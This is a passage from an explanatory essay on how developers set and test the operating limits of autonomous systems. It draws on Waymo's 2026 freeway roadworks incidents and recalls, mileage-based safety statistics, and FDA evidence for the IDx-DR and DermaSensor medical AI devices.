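Making the envelope smaller may lower the failure rate inside it, but it also leaves more situations outside for the system to recognise. The delivery robot's five conditions cover 14% of the forecast orders. Suppose orders arrive from all conditions and the software wrongly accepts 5% of those outside the envelope. It then accepts the 14% of orders inside the envelope plus another 4.3% from outside, so nearly a quarter of its runs take place outside the envelope. With 80% coverage and the same detector, 1.2% of runs would be outside. To keep that share to 1% with 14% coverage, the software could accept only about one in 600 of the orders it should refuse.

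An operator whose robots refuse six orders out of seven also has a strong reason to send some out anyway. Overriding 2% of correct refusals would put about 11% of runs outside the envelope, even with a perfect detector. The operator knows about these runs, so they aren't undetected exits, but the developer also has to count their failures in the overall rate.

Someone still has to deliver the orders that the robot refuses. Suppose vans deliver them, with equally serious failures on 0.5% of trips. An envelope that covers 14% of orders, with a 0.1% failure rate inside it, gives an average failure rate of 0.44% across all deliveries. One that covers 60%, with a 0.2% failure rate, gives 0.32%. The envelope with the worse test result would therefore prevent more harm, provided that the robot stayed inside it.

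A developer can still have good reasons to start with a small ODD. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that a smaller ODD reduces the risk from traffic but can't eliminate it, because the assumptions behind the boundary may be wrong. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) recommends checking early in development that real sites fit the ODD, to avoid investing in a vehicle with no practical use.

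## What the record of self-driving cars shows

Makers of driverless cars must declare an operational design domain (ODD) to regulators before carrying the public, so outsiders can follow changes to these envelopes more easily than changes to most others. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has the fullest record. It began carrying passengers on US freeways in November 2025, restricted its cars there twice the next spring after they drove into roadworks, and stopped all driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after cars drove into roadworks again.

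### How makers declare and change an ODD

In California, a company's deployment permit applies only within the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved. When Waymo received its permit in 2021, the DMV let it operate commercially in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, including in rain or light fog. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to the state's utilities commission, reproduces the much wider ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025. Within the mapped areas, it covers freeways, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. The DMV had approved the same ODD with a different map in March 2025, eight months before the public could ride on freeways.

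The description doesn't exclude roadworks, so a Waymo car that drives into a closed freeway lane has failed inside its approved ODD. But the letter also says Waymo may restrict its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The company therefore works with a smaller boundary inside the approved one, which it can move without a new permit. The approved ODD doesn't show where that inner boundary is on a given day.

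Under the rules that took effect in 2018, an applicant summarises the testing it did within its operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that it considers the vehicles safe there. It must apply again to go beyond the ODD. The rules don't require the applicant to say which test results it had seen when it chose the boundary.

California also sets some limits itself. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a rule that keeps heavy vehicles off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except when travelling to their ODD. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can now order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. A company can't fit these limits to its own test results, because it doesn't choose them.

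In Europe, the manufacturer describes the ODD and an approval authority checks it. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, the authority assesses the manufacturer's documents and tests the vehicle in situations relevant to its ODD. A manufacturer that later changes an approved design must tell the authority, which decides whether to require more tests. The UN regulation of June 2026, which is built around a safety case, also relies on an authority's judgement of the manufacturer's evidence.

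UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, puts more emphasis on change. It calls for the developer to monitor the product in service for signs that an assumption in the safety case was wrong, and to re-examine the case when the product or its ODD changes. It does not set a minimum mileage or a pass mark.

| | Asks when the maker drew the boundary? | Asks for new evidence after a change? |
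|---|---|---|
| California permit | No | Yes, for a wider ODD. No, for reopening roads inside the approved one, unless the DMV has restricted the permit. |
| EU and UN approval | No | If the authority considers it necessary |
| UL 4600 | No | Yes, but the developer and an independent assessor judge how much |

A manufacturer could satisfy any of these with an ODD drawn after testing to fit its good results, and reviewers would find out only if they asked.

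### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began driving passenger cars on freeways without a human specialist in January 2024, in Phoenix, with only employees as riders. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) cites millions of earlier freeway miles in trucks and cars with a specialist on board, along with structured testing and simulation. Employees, journalists and other guests then rode on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced public freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and again cited millions of miles.

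This was a staged release, cautious by industry standards. But neither announcement gives a failure rate, a pass mark or the number of roadworks the cars had passed, and roadworks caused the trouble five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put mitigations in place |
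| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 to 29 June | | Waymo decides on a recall, updates the software and resumes freeway service from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes | |
| 11 November | | California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways |
| 17 November | | Waymo's nationwide pause becomes public |
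| 19 November | | Waymo files a second freeway recall, without a fix |

The account of events up to June comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency, on 17 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo said the events occurred because some cars had failed to recognise the roadworks and some had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

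According to NHTSA's amended report of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway roadworks better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may have entered them. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight autumn incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, so it is unclear whether these are the three that the recall documents date to 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing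 the traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

A DMV spokesman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the latest incidents had followed corrective action taken after those in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated" and reported no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

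*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that California's order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service. The company can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, which is safer for road workers. But as with the delivery robot's attendants, Waymo will have to decide before testing how to count a run in which the specialist takes over just before the cones.

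### What each restart rested on

Waymo reopened the freeways to its cars twice in 2026, each time implying that they could now handle roadworks. For the first restart, after the April incidents, the recall report mentions mitigations including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". It describes no test of them and gives no date for the restart. The mitigations may have worked on closed ramps like those in Phoenix, but the seven cars in the Bay Area made a different error, passing between cones from an adjacent lane.

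The record of the second restart includes dates but no test results. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June. It had been investigating since 19 May, so it may well have tested the software in simulation, on closed courses or with specialists before installing it. Federal regulators ask for a description of the remedy on their form, but Waymo had no obligation to add test results. Outsiders cannot tell from the filing how many roadworks the updated cars passed before they carried passengers again, or how many failures Waymo would have tolerated.

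An outsider also cannot tell whether the June software reduced the problem. The recall documents list 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals cannot be compared directly, because the cars were under restrictions for part of the spring and the fleet had grown by the autumn. A fair comparison needs the number of closed lanes the cars encountered in each period. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars fail at no more than one closure in 1,000 would take 2,995 closures without an incident.

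The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake. Betschinske and colleagues take the usual road-testing calculation from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards from a vehicle's intended functions. It assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate per mile, but Waymo's 13 spring incidents are closer to three independent events than to 13. Clustering also makes a period without incidents less reassuring, because a fleet can drive a long way without meeting an awkward layout of cones and then fail seven times in one day.

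Waymo's record on school buses is another reason to test a fix separately. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

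Narrowing an envelope requires less proof than reopening it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. While it worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. An NHTSA notice confirms that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The DMV's ODD still allowed all rain, so this was a change to the inner boundary. Keeping cars off roads that may flood is a sensible precaution even if nobody has measured how much it helps.

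Cruise, a competitor that General Motors then controlled, made a similar change in 2022. One of its driverless cars crashed in San Francisco that June while turning left across oncoming traffic. According to its recall report, Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they ran. It updated the software in 80 cars in July, then gradually allowed the turns again. The ban was certain to prevent that kind of crash, but the weeks without those turns provided no evidence about how the updated cars would handle them. Likewise, a month of driving on city streets can't establish that Waymo's cars are safe on freeways.

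### A good average and a bad condition

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, including the months of the spring incidents, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, describe in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They start with police records of crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and limit both to the relevant vehicles and roads. They adjust for unreported injury crashes. They also weight each small area by how much Waymo drives there, because robotaxis spend more of their time in dense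 districts, where people crash more often.

Weighting the human benchmark by where the robotaxis drive can change the result a lot. Suppose people have five injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.6. A robotaxi company that does 60% of its driving in the centre should compare itself with 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. If its cars have 1.5 crashes per million miles, the reduction is 42% against the unweighted benchmark and 61% against the weighted one. The second figure is fairer, although matching by place doesn't fully account for weather or time of day.

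In its January 2026 letter, Waymo described its benchmarks as covering surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. A comparison with those benchmarks supports Waymo's service in cities but has little bearing on whether the cars can handle a closed lane at freeway speed.

Even a benchmark that included freeways would leave room for one very dangerous condition. Suppose Waymo's cars crashed three times as often as people in some condition that made up 2% of their miles, and that people crashed equally often everywhere. If r is the cars' crash rate in all other conditions, as a share of the human rate, then

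0.98 r + 0.02 × 3 = 0.18

and r is about 0.12. The cars would have 88% fewer crashes than people almost everywhere, and the average would still be 82% fewer. A road worker in the remaining 2% would face triple the usual danger.

The crash rate also leaves out the freeway incidents, because Waymo reported no collisions in them. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone counts as a success in the crash analysis but as a failure in the DMV's assessment. Both assessments can be right. The crash analysis is a reason to keep the city service running, and the incidents are a reason to suspend the freeway service until Waymo has tested its cars on freeway roadworks separately.

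### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In *Driving to Safety*, they took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet was no worse. The calculation is the one that gave 299 runs for the delivery robot, with a much lower limit on the failure rate:

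n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

It takes all 275 million miles to support a single claim about the average across driving conditions. A developer who wants to make the same claim about each condition separately needs far more miles.

| Claim, each with 95% confidence | Miles without a death |
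|---|---|
| The average over the whole ODD is no worse than the human rate | 275 million |
| The same for each of ten conditions, taken one at a time | 2.75 billion |
| The same for all ten conditions at once | 4.86 billion |
| The same for one condition that makes up 1% of ordinary driving | 27.5 billion in total, to collect 275 million in that condition |

If a developer splits 275 million miles without a death equally among ten conditions, the upper bound on the death rate in each is 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. People die less often per mile on freeways than on other roads, so a claim about freeway safety should face a stricter limit. If the human rate on freeways were half the average, the fleet would need 550 million freeway miles without a death to support the claim.

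Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the figure in the first row of the table, but they combine many software versions and several inner boundaries. That figure also applies only if nobody died in a crash that the test counts.

Standards bodies have not settled what to do about such distances. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, a developer repeats the derivation for every hazardous behaviour it identifies. For unwanted emergency braking, for example, the benchmark can be the distance people drive between rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues also point out that the distances become infeasible for highly automated cars. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, therefore suggests that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems do. That much testing is feasible, but the draft's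 suggestion doesn't make the proof any stronger.

A better approach is to count a more common failure. Testing against Kalra and Paddock's injury rate of 77 per 100 million miles takes only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Entering a closed lane is even more common among cars prone to it, and a developer can set up closures on a test track. If cars came upon a closed freeway lane once every 2,000 miles, passing the 2,995 closures without entering a closed lane would take about six million miles of ordinary driving. A company that had already driven "millions of miles" on freeways before launch could manage that. Track tests would take far fewer miles but would cover only the layouts somebody thought to build.

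### Carrying confidence into a wider ODD

A developer that has driven safely for years in one operational design domain (ODD) would like that record to count when it moves to a wider one. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues have developed a way to work out how much it should count, called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates them all as data arrive. Few people can defend such a detailed starting belief. In the conservative version, the developer states only one or two beliefs it can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with them.

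Suppose the developer starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a very low rate, and wants to show that it is at most b, a higher one. The least favourable belief puts all the remaining probability just above b, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n runs without a failure, the developer's confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

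*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to justify cautious deployment, in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat longer one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies what a developer can conclude from good but uncertain reasons to think a system is at least as safe as one with a known record.

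For example, suppose a redesigned delivery robot runs on dry pavements, and its developer wants to add wet pavements to its ODD, with a failure rate of at most 1%.

1. From the design and closed-site tests, the developer is 50% confident that the robot fails on at most 0.05% of dry runs. After 2,000 clean dry runs, the formula gives at least 98.2% confidence that the dry failure rate is at most 0.25%.
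2. From what they know of the brakes, tyres and sensors, the engineers are 90% confident that the robot fails at most twice as often on wet pavement. The two beliefs could be wrong by 1.8% and 10%, so the developer can be at least 88.2% confident that the wet failure rate is at most 0.5%.
3. Using 88.2% as the starting confidence for wet pavement, the developer needs 185 clean wet runs to be 95% confident that the robot fails on at most 1% of them.

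Without the dry record, the ordinary test would take 299 clean wet runs. Its 95% means that an unsafe robot would pass at most 5% of the time, whatever anyone believes about the robot. The Bayesian 95% is instead a degree of belief, and it's only as good as the beliefs that went into it.

The second step affects the result most. If the engineers were only 80% confident that wet pavement at most doubles the failure rate, the developer would need 331 wet runs without a failure, and would do better to ignore the dry record and run the ordinary test. The engineers' confidence must also take the dry results into account, and they should write it down before seeing any wet results. The runs must be independent, and the system must stay the same throughout. After a failure, the developer needs an extra assumption about how low the failure rate could be, because a robot that never fails could not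 have produced that result.

The equivalent second step for Waymo would have been to state, before opening its freeway service, how much more often its cars might fail on freeways than on city streets. Its city record justifies high confidence in many abilities needed on both, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The record is much weaker evidence of how the cars would handle closed ramps and lines of cones at 65 mph, which are rare on city streets. For those, an honest developer would probably have had to set its confidence so low that the city miles didn't count, and to test the cars on closures before opening the service.

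## What the record of medical AI shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence behind many devices' statements of intended use, so outsiders can compare the patients in a trial with the patients the label covers. For IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, the two groups match closely. DermaSensor, a hand-held device that shines light on skin lesions, has an age limit on its label that its main trial didn't have.

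### How intended use limits a device

The limits of IDx-DR (Innolitics, 2022) and DermaSensor (Innolitics, 2024) appear in FDA documents, and the consultancy Innolitics keeps copies.

| Limit | IDx-DR | DermaSensor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | People aged 40 and over with a lesion that suggests one of the three common skin cancers |
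| Users | Healthcare providers | Physicians who are not dermatologists |
| Equipment | One camera, the Topcon NW400 | The maker's own hand-held unit |
| Purpose | Detecting retinopathy that is more than mild | Helping to decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist |

What a device is used for matters as much as which patients it is used on. Doctors may use DermaSensor only on lesions they already find suspicious, not for screening. In its main trial, the device caught 96.3% of high-risk lesions in patients aged 40 and over, but it also flagged about 80% of the harmless ones. About one lesion in six in that age group was high-risk, so roughly one flag in five was correct. If a clinic used the device to screen 1,000 lesions of which ten were cancers, the device would flag about 800 to catch nearly all ten.

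Limits on who may use a device can determine which rules apply to it. DermaSensor's regulatory class covers only devices for physicians without training in skin cancer, whereas MelaFind's label required users to be trained dermatologists. In March 2026 the FDA created, by final order, a separate class for skin-lesion software used by trained physicians (Federal Register, 2026).

DermaSensor's maker also tested whether users understood the limits. In a simulated clinic, all 30 participants could identify what the device was for and when not to use it. Half of them were nurses or physician assistants, although the label names only physicians. A test like this is a useful check on the wording, but it doesn't measure how often busy doctors will use the device outside its limits, for example on a 35-year-old.

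### Claims about a subgroup

Under the FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, a maker that wants to claim good performance in a particular group of patients should specify the analysis in advance, include enough cases in the group to support the claim, and adjust the statistics if it makes several claims. Results for other groups can still be reported as description. The guidance formally covers only software that marks radiology images, so it doesn't apply to either device here, but the same reasoning holds because chance can distort results from small groups of skin lesions in the same way.

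To show with 95% confidence that a device catches at least 90% of cancers in one group, its maker needs at least 29 cancers in that group, even if the device misses none, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. For three such claims that split the 5% chance of error equally, the maker needs at least 39 cancers per claim. A trial with 200 cancers overall can easily have fewer than ten in the group a claim covers.

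### IDx-DR and its trial

The maker of IDx-DR fixed the intended use and the required performance before a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software caught | 85% | 87.2% |
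| Specificity, the share of people without it whom the software cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| People with usable images | – | 96.1% |

The estimated sensitivity is only slightly above the requirement. The software caught 173 of 198 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 82% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%. The kind of test planned for the delivery robot would have ruled that out only if the software had missed at most 21 cases, and it missed 25. The evidence for specificity is stronger, because the lower end of its interval is above 82.5%.

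The researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases of eye disease. This enrichment saves time but can raise the software's measured sensitivity if it brings in more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Suppose a program catches 95% of severe cases and 80% of milder ones. If a third of the cases in ordinary clinics are severe, its sensitivity there is 85%. In a trial where half are severe, it would be 87.5%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the groups back to their usual proportions, and the published 87.2% and 90.7% include a correction for enrichment. The raw figures were 87.4% and 89.5%, so the correction made little difference here.

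Unusable images are a larger concern, because the software's own quality check determines which images are accepted. This check acts as an inner boundary of the envelope, and the sensitivity and specificity figures exclude people whose images fail it. In a later reanalysis of 850 participants, 31 had no result. Counting all 31 as errors lowers sensitivity to 85.2% and specificity to 85.9%, both still above the requirements. A maker that reported results only for accepted images could improve its figures by rejecting more of the difficult ones.

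The share of usable images also depends on whether staff use drops to widen patients' pupils. Without the drops, the software could analyse images from only 533 of the 850 participants, or 63%. A clinic that doesn't use them would get no result for more than a third of its patients.

### A new version tested on the old patients

In June 2022 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new quality check, based on a reanalysis of images from the same trial. The intended use stayed the same. The new check accepted slightly more of the first photographs but fewer of the final ones, and left 41 people without a result instead of 31. Whether the new version looks better depends on how the analysis counts people without a result.

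| People without a result | Sensitivity, old version | Sensitivity, new version | Specificity, old version | Specificity, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Counted as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Counted as correct | 87.7% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| All referred to a specialist | 87.7% | 88.2% | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The first three rows are in the clearance document reproduced by Innolitics. The last row combines figures from the two above it and is the most realistic for a clinic that refers everyone the software can't assess. Such a clinic would catch everyone in that group who has the disease, but it would also make more unnecessary referrals. The differences between the versions amount to a few patients and could be due to chance. Even so, the new version scores better on both measures when people without a result are left out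 and worse on both when they are counted as errors, so a maker and a critic could each choose the method that supports their case.

Reusing the trial was reasonable for a small change, since repeating it would have meant photographing hundreds more people and grading their images. But the existing images were already years old, and the clearance document doesn't describe the data used to develop the new quality check. If the engineers had studied the trial's rejected images while designing the check, the trial was no longer a held-out test. The FDA's controls on reusing test data, such as keeping developers away from the cases, are meant to prevent this.

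Old images also can't show how operators would respond to the new check. When the software rejects a photograph, the operator takes another one, so a stricter check might have led to better pictures rather than fewer results. The maker partly addressed this in a separate usability test, in which people without camera experience took four acceptable images in simulated use, but a full answer would require testing with new patients.

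### DermaSensor's age limit

The FDA authorised DermaSensor on 12 January 2024. It was the first AI device for detecting skin cancer that the agency had authorised for non-specialists, according to Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*. The main trial, DERM-SUCCESS, took place in 22 primary care clinics in the US and Australia. Doctors scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions without seeing the device's verdict, then took biopsies of them all. Pathologists found 224 high-risk lesions, and the device had flagged 214 of these, or 95.5%. (Nineteen of the 224 were highly atypical moles, which are not cancers but which the trial counted with melanoma.)

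The algorithm performed about as well on new patients as on the data its developers had used for tuning. It caught 96.5% of high-risk lesions in the tuning data and 95.5% in the trial. Of the harmless lesions that a doctor had biopsied, it cleared 20.6% in the tuning data and 20.7% in the trial. Its results for single lesions were much less stable. When doctors scanned the same lesion twice, the second scan repeated a reassuring first result only 46% of the time.

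The trial was open to anyone aged 22 or over, but the device is labeled only for patients aged 40 or over. If somebody chose that limit after seeing the results, the 96.3% figure for the remaining patients is slightly inflated.

The trial's registration can't show whether the age limit of 40 was set before or after testing. The trial ran from August 2020 to December 2021, but its sponsor first submitted the registry entry on 13 November 2024, according to the copy kept by Syfrah (2024). That was nearly three years after the trial ended and ten months after the authorisation. The full entry criteria in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Study of Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic-Scattering Spectroscopy (ESS)* set a minimum age of 22 and don't mention 40.

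Other evidence suggests that the limit came after the results. The developers had trained and tuned the algorithm partly on lesions from people in their twenties and thirties, and the trial's main success measures covered all ages. *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study with a handheld elastic scattering spectroscopy* (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023) had reported the all-ages figures of 95.5% and 20.7% by November 2023. But the FDA's account of the trial gives neither a date nor a reason for the limit, and the maker could have planned a separate analysis of older patients before anyone saw the data. A dated trial protocol or the maker's original application would show whether the limit came before or after the results.

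### Seven lesions in younger patients

Seven of the 224 high-risk lesions were in people under 40, and the device caught five of them. *Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that excluding these seven lesions raises the overall sensitivity from 95.5% to 96.3%. Catching five of seven is compatible with a true sensitivity in this age group anywhere from 29% to 96%.

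The trial provides little evidence that the device works worse in younger people. It detected 71% of lesions in the younger group and 96% in the older group, but comparing these rates is misleading because all seven lesions in the younger group were melanomas or severely atypical moles. The device detects these less often than the other two cancers at any age. Among patients aged 40 and over, it detected 37 of 41 lesions of this type, or 90%. If age made no difference and the six misses fell at random among all 48 such lesions, two or more would be among the younger group's seven about 21% of the time.

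The label also treated other groups with weak results differently. The table shows how well the device performed on melanomas and severely atypical moles. It also shows how much the device's advice changed the share of these lesions that primary care doctors caught in a separate study using photographs.

| Group | Caught by the device | Change in the doctors' sensitivity | Treatment on the label |
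|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5 of 7 | −3 points (4 lesions) | Excluded |
| 40 and over | 37 of 41 | +9 points (21 lesions) | Included |
| Over 80 | 2 of 3 | No lesions | Included |
| Skin type IV, which tans well and burns little | 4 of 5 | −15 points (2 lesions) | Included, with a caution |

Excluding every group with a poor result would also have left out people over 80 and people with type IV skin. A reviewer counting candidate envelopes would have to include all of these options, along with limits by body site and cancer type.

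Even so, the choice of age limit makes little difference to the main claim. The 95% interval for patients aged 40 and over starts at 92.9%. If the limit had been the best of 20 candidates, a corrected interval would start at about 90.7%, still above the trial's goal of 90%. The correction is small because the device missed few lesions in any large group and the limit removed only two of its ten misses.

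For melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, the evidence is much weaker. More than 80% of the high-risk lesions in older patients were the other two types, so the 96.3% mostly reflects those types. The interval for melanomas and severely atypical moles in this age group is 77% to 97%, before any correction. Across all ages, the device caught 24 of the 29 confirmed melanomas.

The lower rate of cancer in young people is also a good reason for an age limit, regardless of the device's misses. In the trial, 3% of suspicious lesions in people under 40 were high-risk, compared with 16% in older patients. The device flagged 158 lesions in the younger group to catch five that were high-risk. That is about 32 referrals for each high-risk lesion caught, compared with between five and six in the older group. A maker could have foreseen this from cancer statistics before the trial, and a limit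 set for that reason wouldn't bias the sensitivity figure. If this was the reason, it should be on record beside the limit.

### Later tests of DermaSensor

None of the later studies tests the age limit. The company-funded study by Hartman and colleagues was published after DERM-SUCCESS had finished, but the two ran alongside each other. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) included patients aged 22 to 92 but gives no results by age. The device caught all 22 cancers, which supports a sensitivity of at least 87% with 95% confidence, but only three of those cancers were melanomas.

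The FDA required the maker to test the device further after it went on sale, in groups representative of the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. A study of lesions that might be melanoma began in October 2024 and plans to enrol 396 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*. It could greatly improve the evidence on melanoma inside the envelope, but its minimum age is 40, so it can't show whether excluding younger people was right. The opposite error, such as including a group that the device serves badly, is more likely to be found.

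### The same device and different patients

Between them, the three studies of DermaSensor show how much results can depend on who picks the lesions.

| Who chose the lesions | Melanomas caught | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors (DERM-SUCCESS) | 24 of 29 (83%) | 281 of 1,355 (21%) |
| Dermatologists (Hartman and colleagues) | 42 of 44 (95%) | 106 of 326 (33%) |
| Patients (Jaklitsch and colleagues) | 3 of 3 | 12 of 128 (9%) |

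The difference in melanomas could be due to chance, but the differences in harmless lesions are too large for that. Dermatologists mostly chose flat, pigmented spots, while many of the lesions that worried patients were rough or scaly growths, which the device tends to flag. Only the first row matches the device's intended use by doctors who are not dermatologists. A maker that quoted the 95% to primary care doctors would be supporting a claim about use inside the envelope with evidence from outside it.

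Performance can also fall when a hospital uses a system as intended. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, though part of the gap may come from a different definition of sepsis. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

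In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening programs for diabetic retinopathy on images from 23,724 US veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers included every image regardless of quality, and some programs may have been built for other cameras, so the test was harder than the makers had agreed to. It was also closer to conditions in a clinic that bought the software and kept its old camera.

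These two studies show that a hospital can't rely on the label alone. An intended-use statement can easily specify a patient's age or a camera's model, but it is much harder to specify how doctors select patients, when they order tests and how they record a diagnosis, and a system can depend on all of these. A hospital can check for such differences by running the system silently on its own patients for a few months before anyone acts on the results. The studies don't show how often medical AI fails at new sites, since researchers may be more likely to test and publish where they suspect a problem.

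### Changes agreed in advance

A maker that improves its software may need a new FDA submission. The FDA cleared the revised IDx-DR about nine months after the date on the application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to instead approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission.

Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans, from December 2024, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For IDx-DR, such a plan could have allowed a new quality check provided that sensitivity stayed above 85% on a fixed number of new patients, with every patient counted. This is close to preregistration, because the maker commits to the test before it has the new version.

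A plan doesn't let a maker change a device's intended use, which is the FDA's term for its general purpose. A plan should normally also leave unchanged the "indications for use", which are the exact patients and conditions the device is for. Retraining DermaSensor to catch more melanomas in people over 40 could fit into a plan, but extending it to people of 30 would normally need a new submission with evidence from that age group. The distinction is sensible because tests inside the old boundary provide little evidence about patients outside it.

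The risk of approving a worse version grows with each planned update, especially if the maker tests all the updates on the same cases, as the developer did in the simulation by Feng and colleagues. A plan that allows many updates should therefore divide the error allowance among them or require new test patients for each.

IDx-DR's device class already had a simpler arrangement. Makers of these devices must have a protocol that defines the level of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Any change above that level requires a new submission, so the protocol doesn't provide advance approval for such changes.

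### Leaving out groups that a system serves badly

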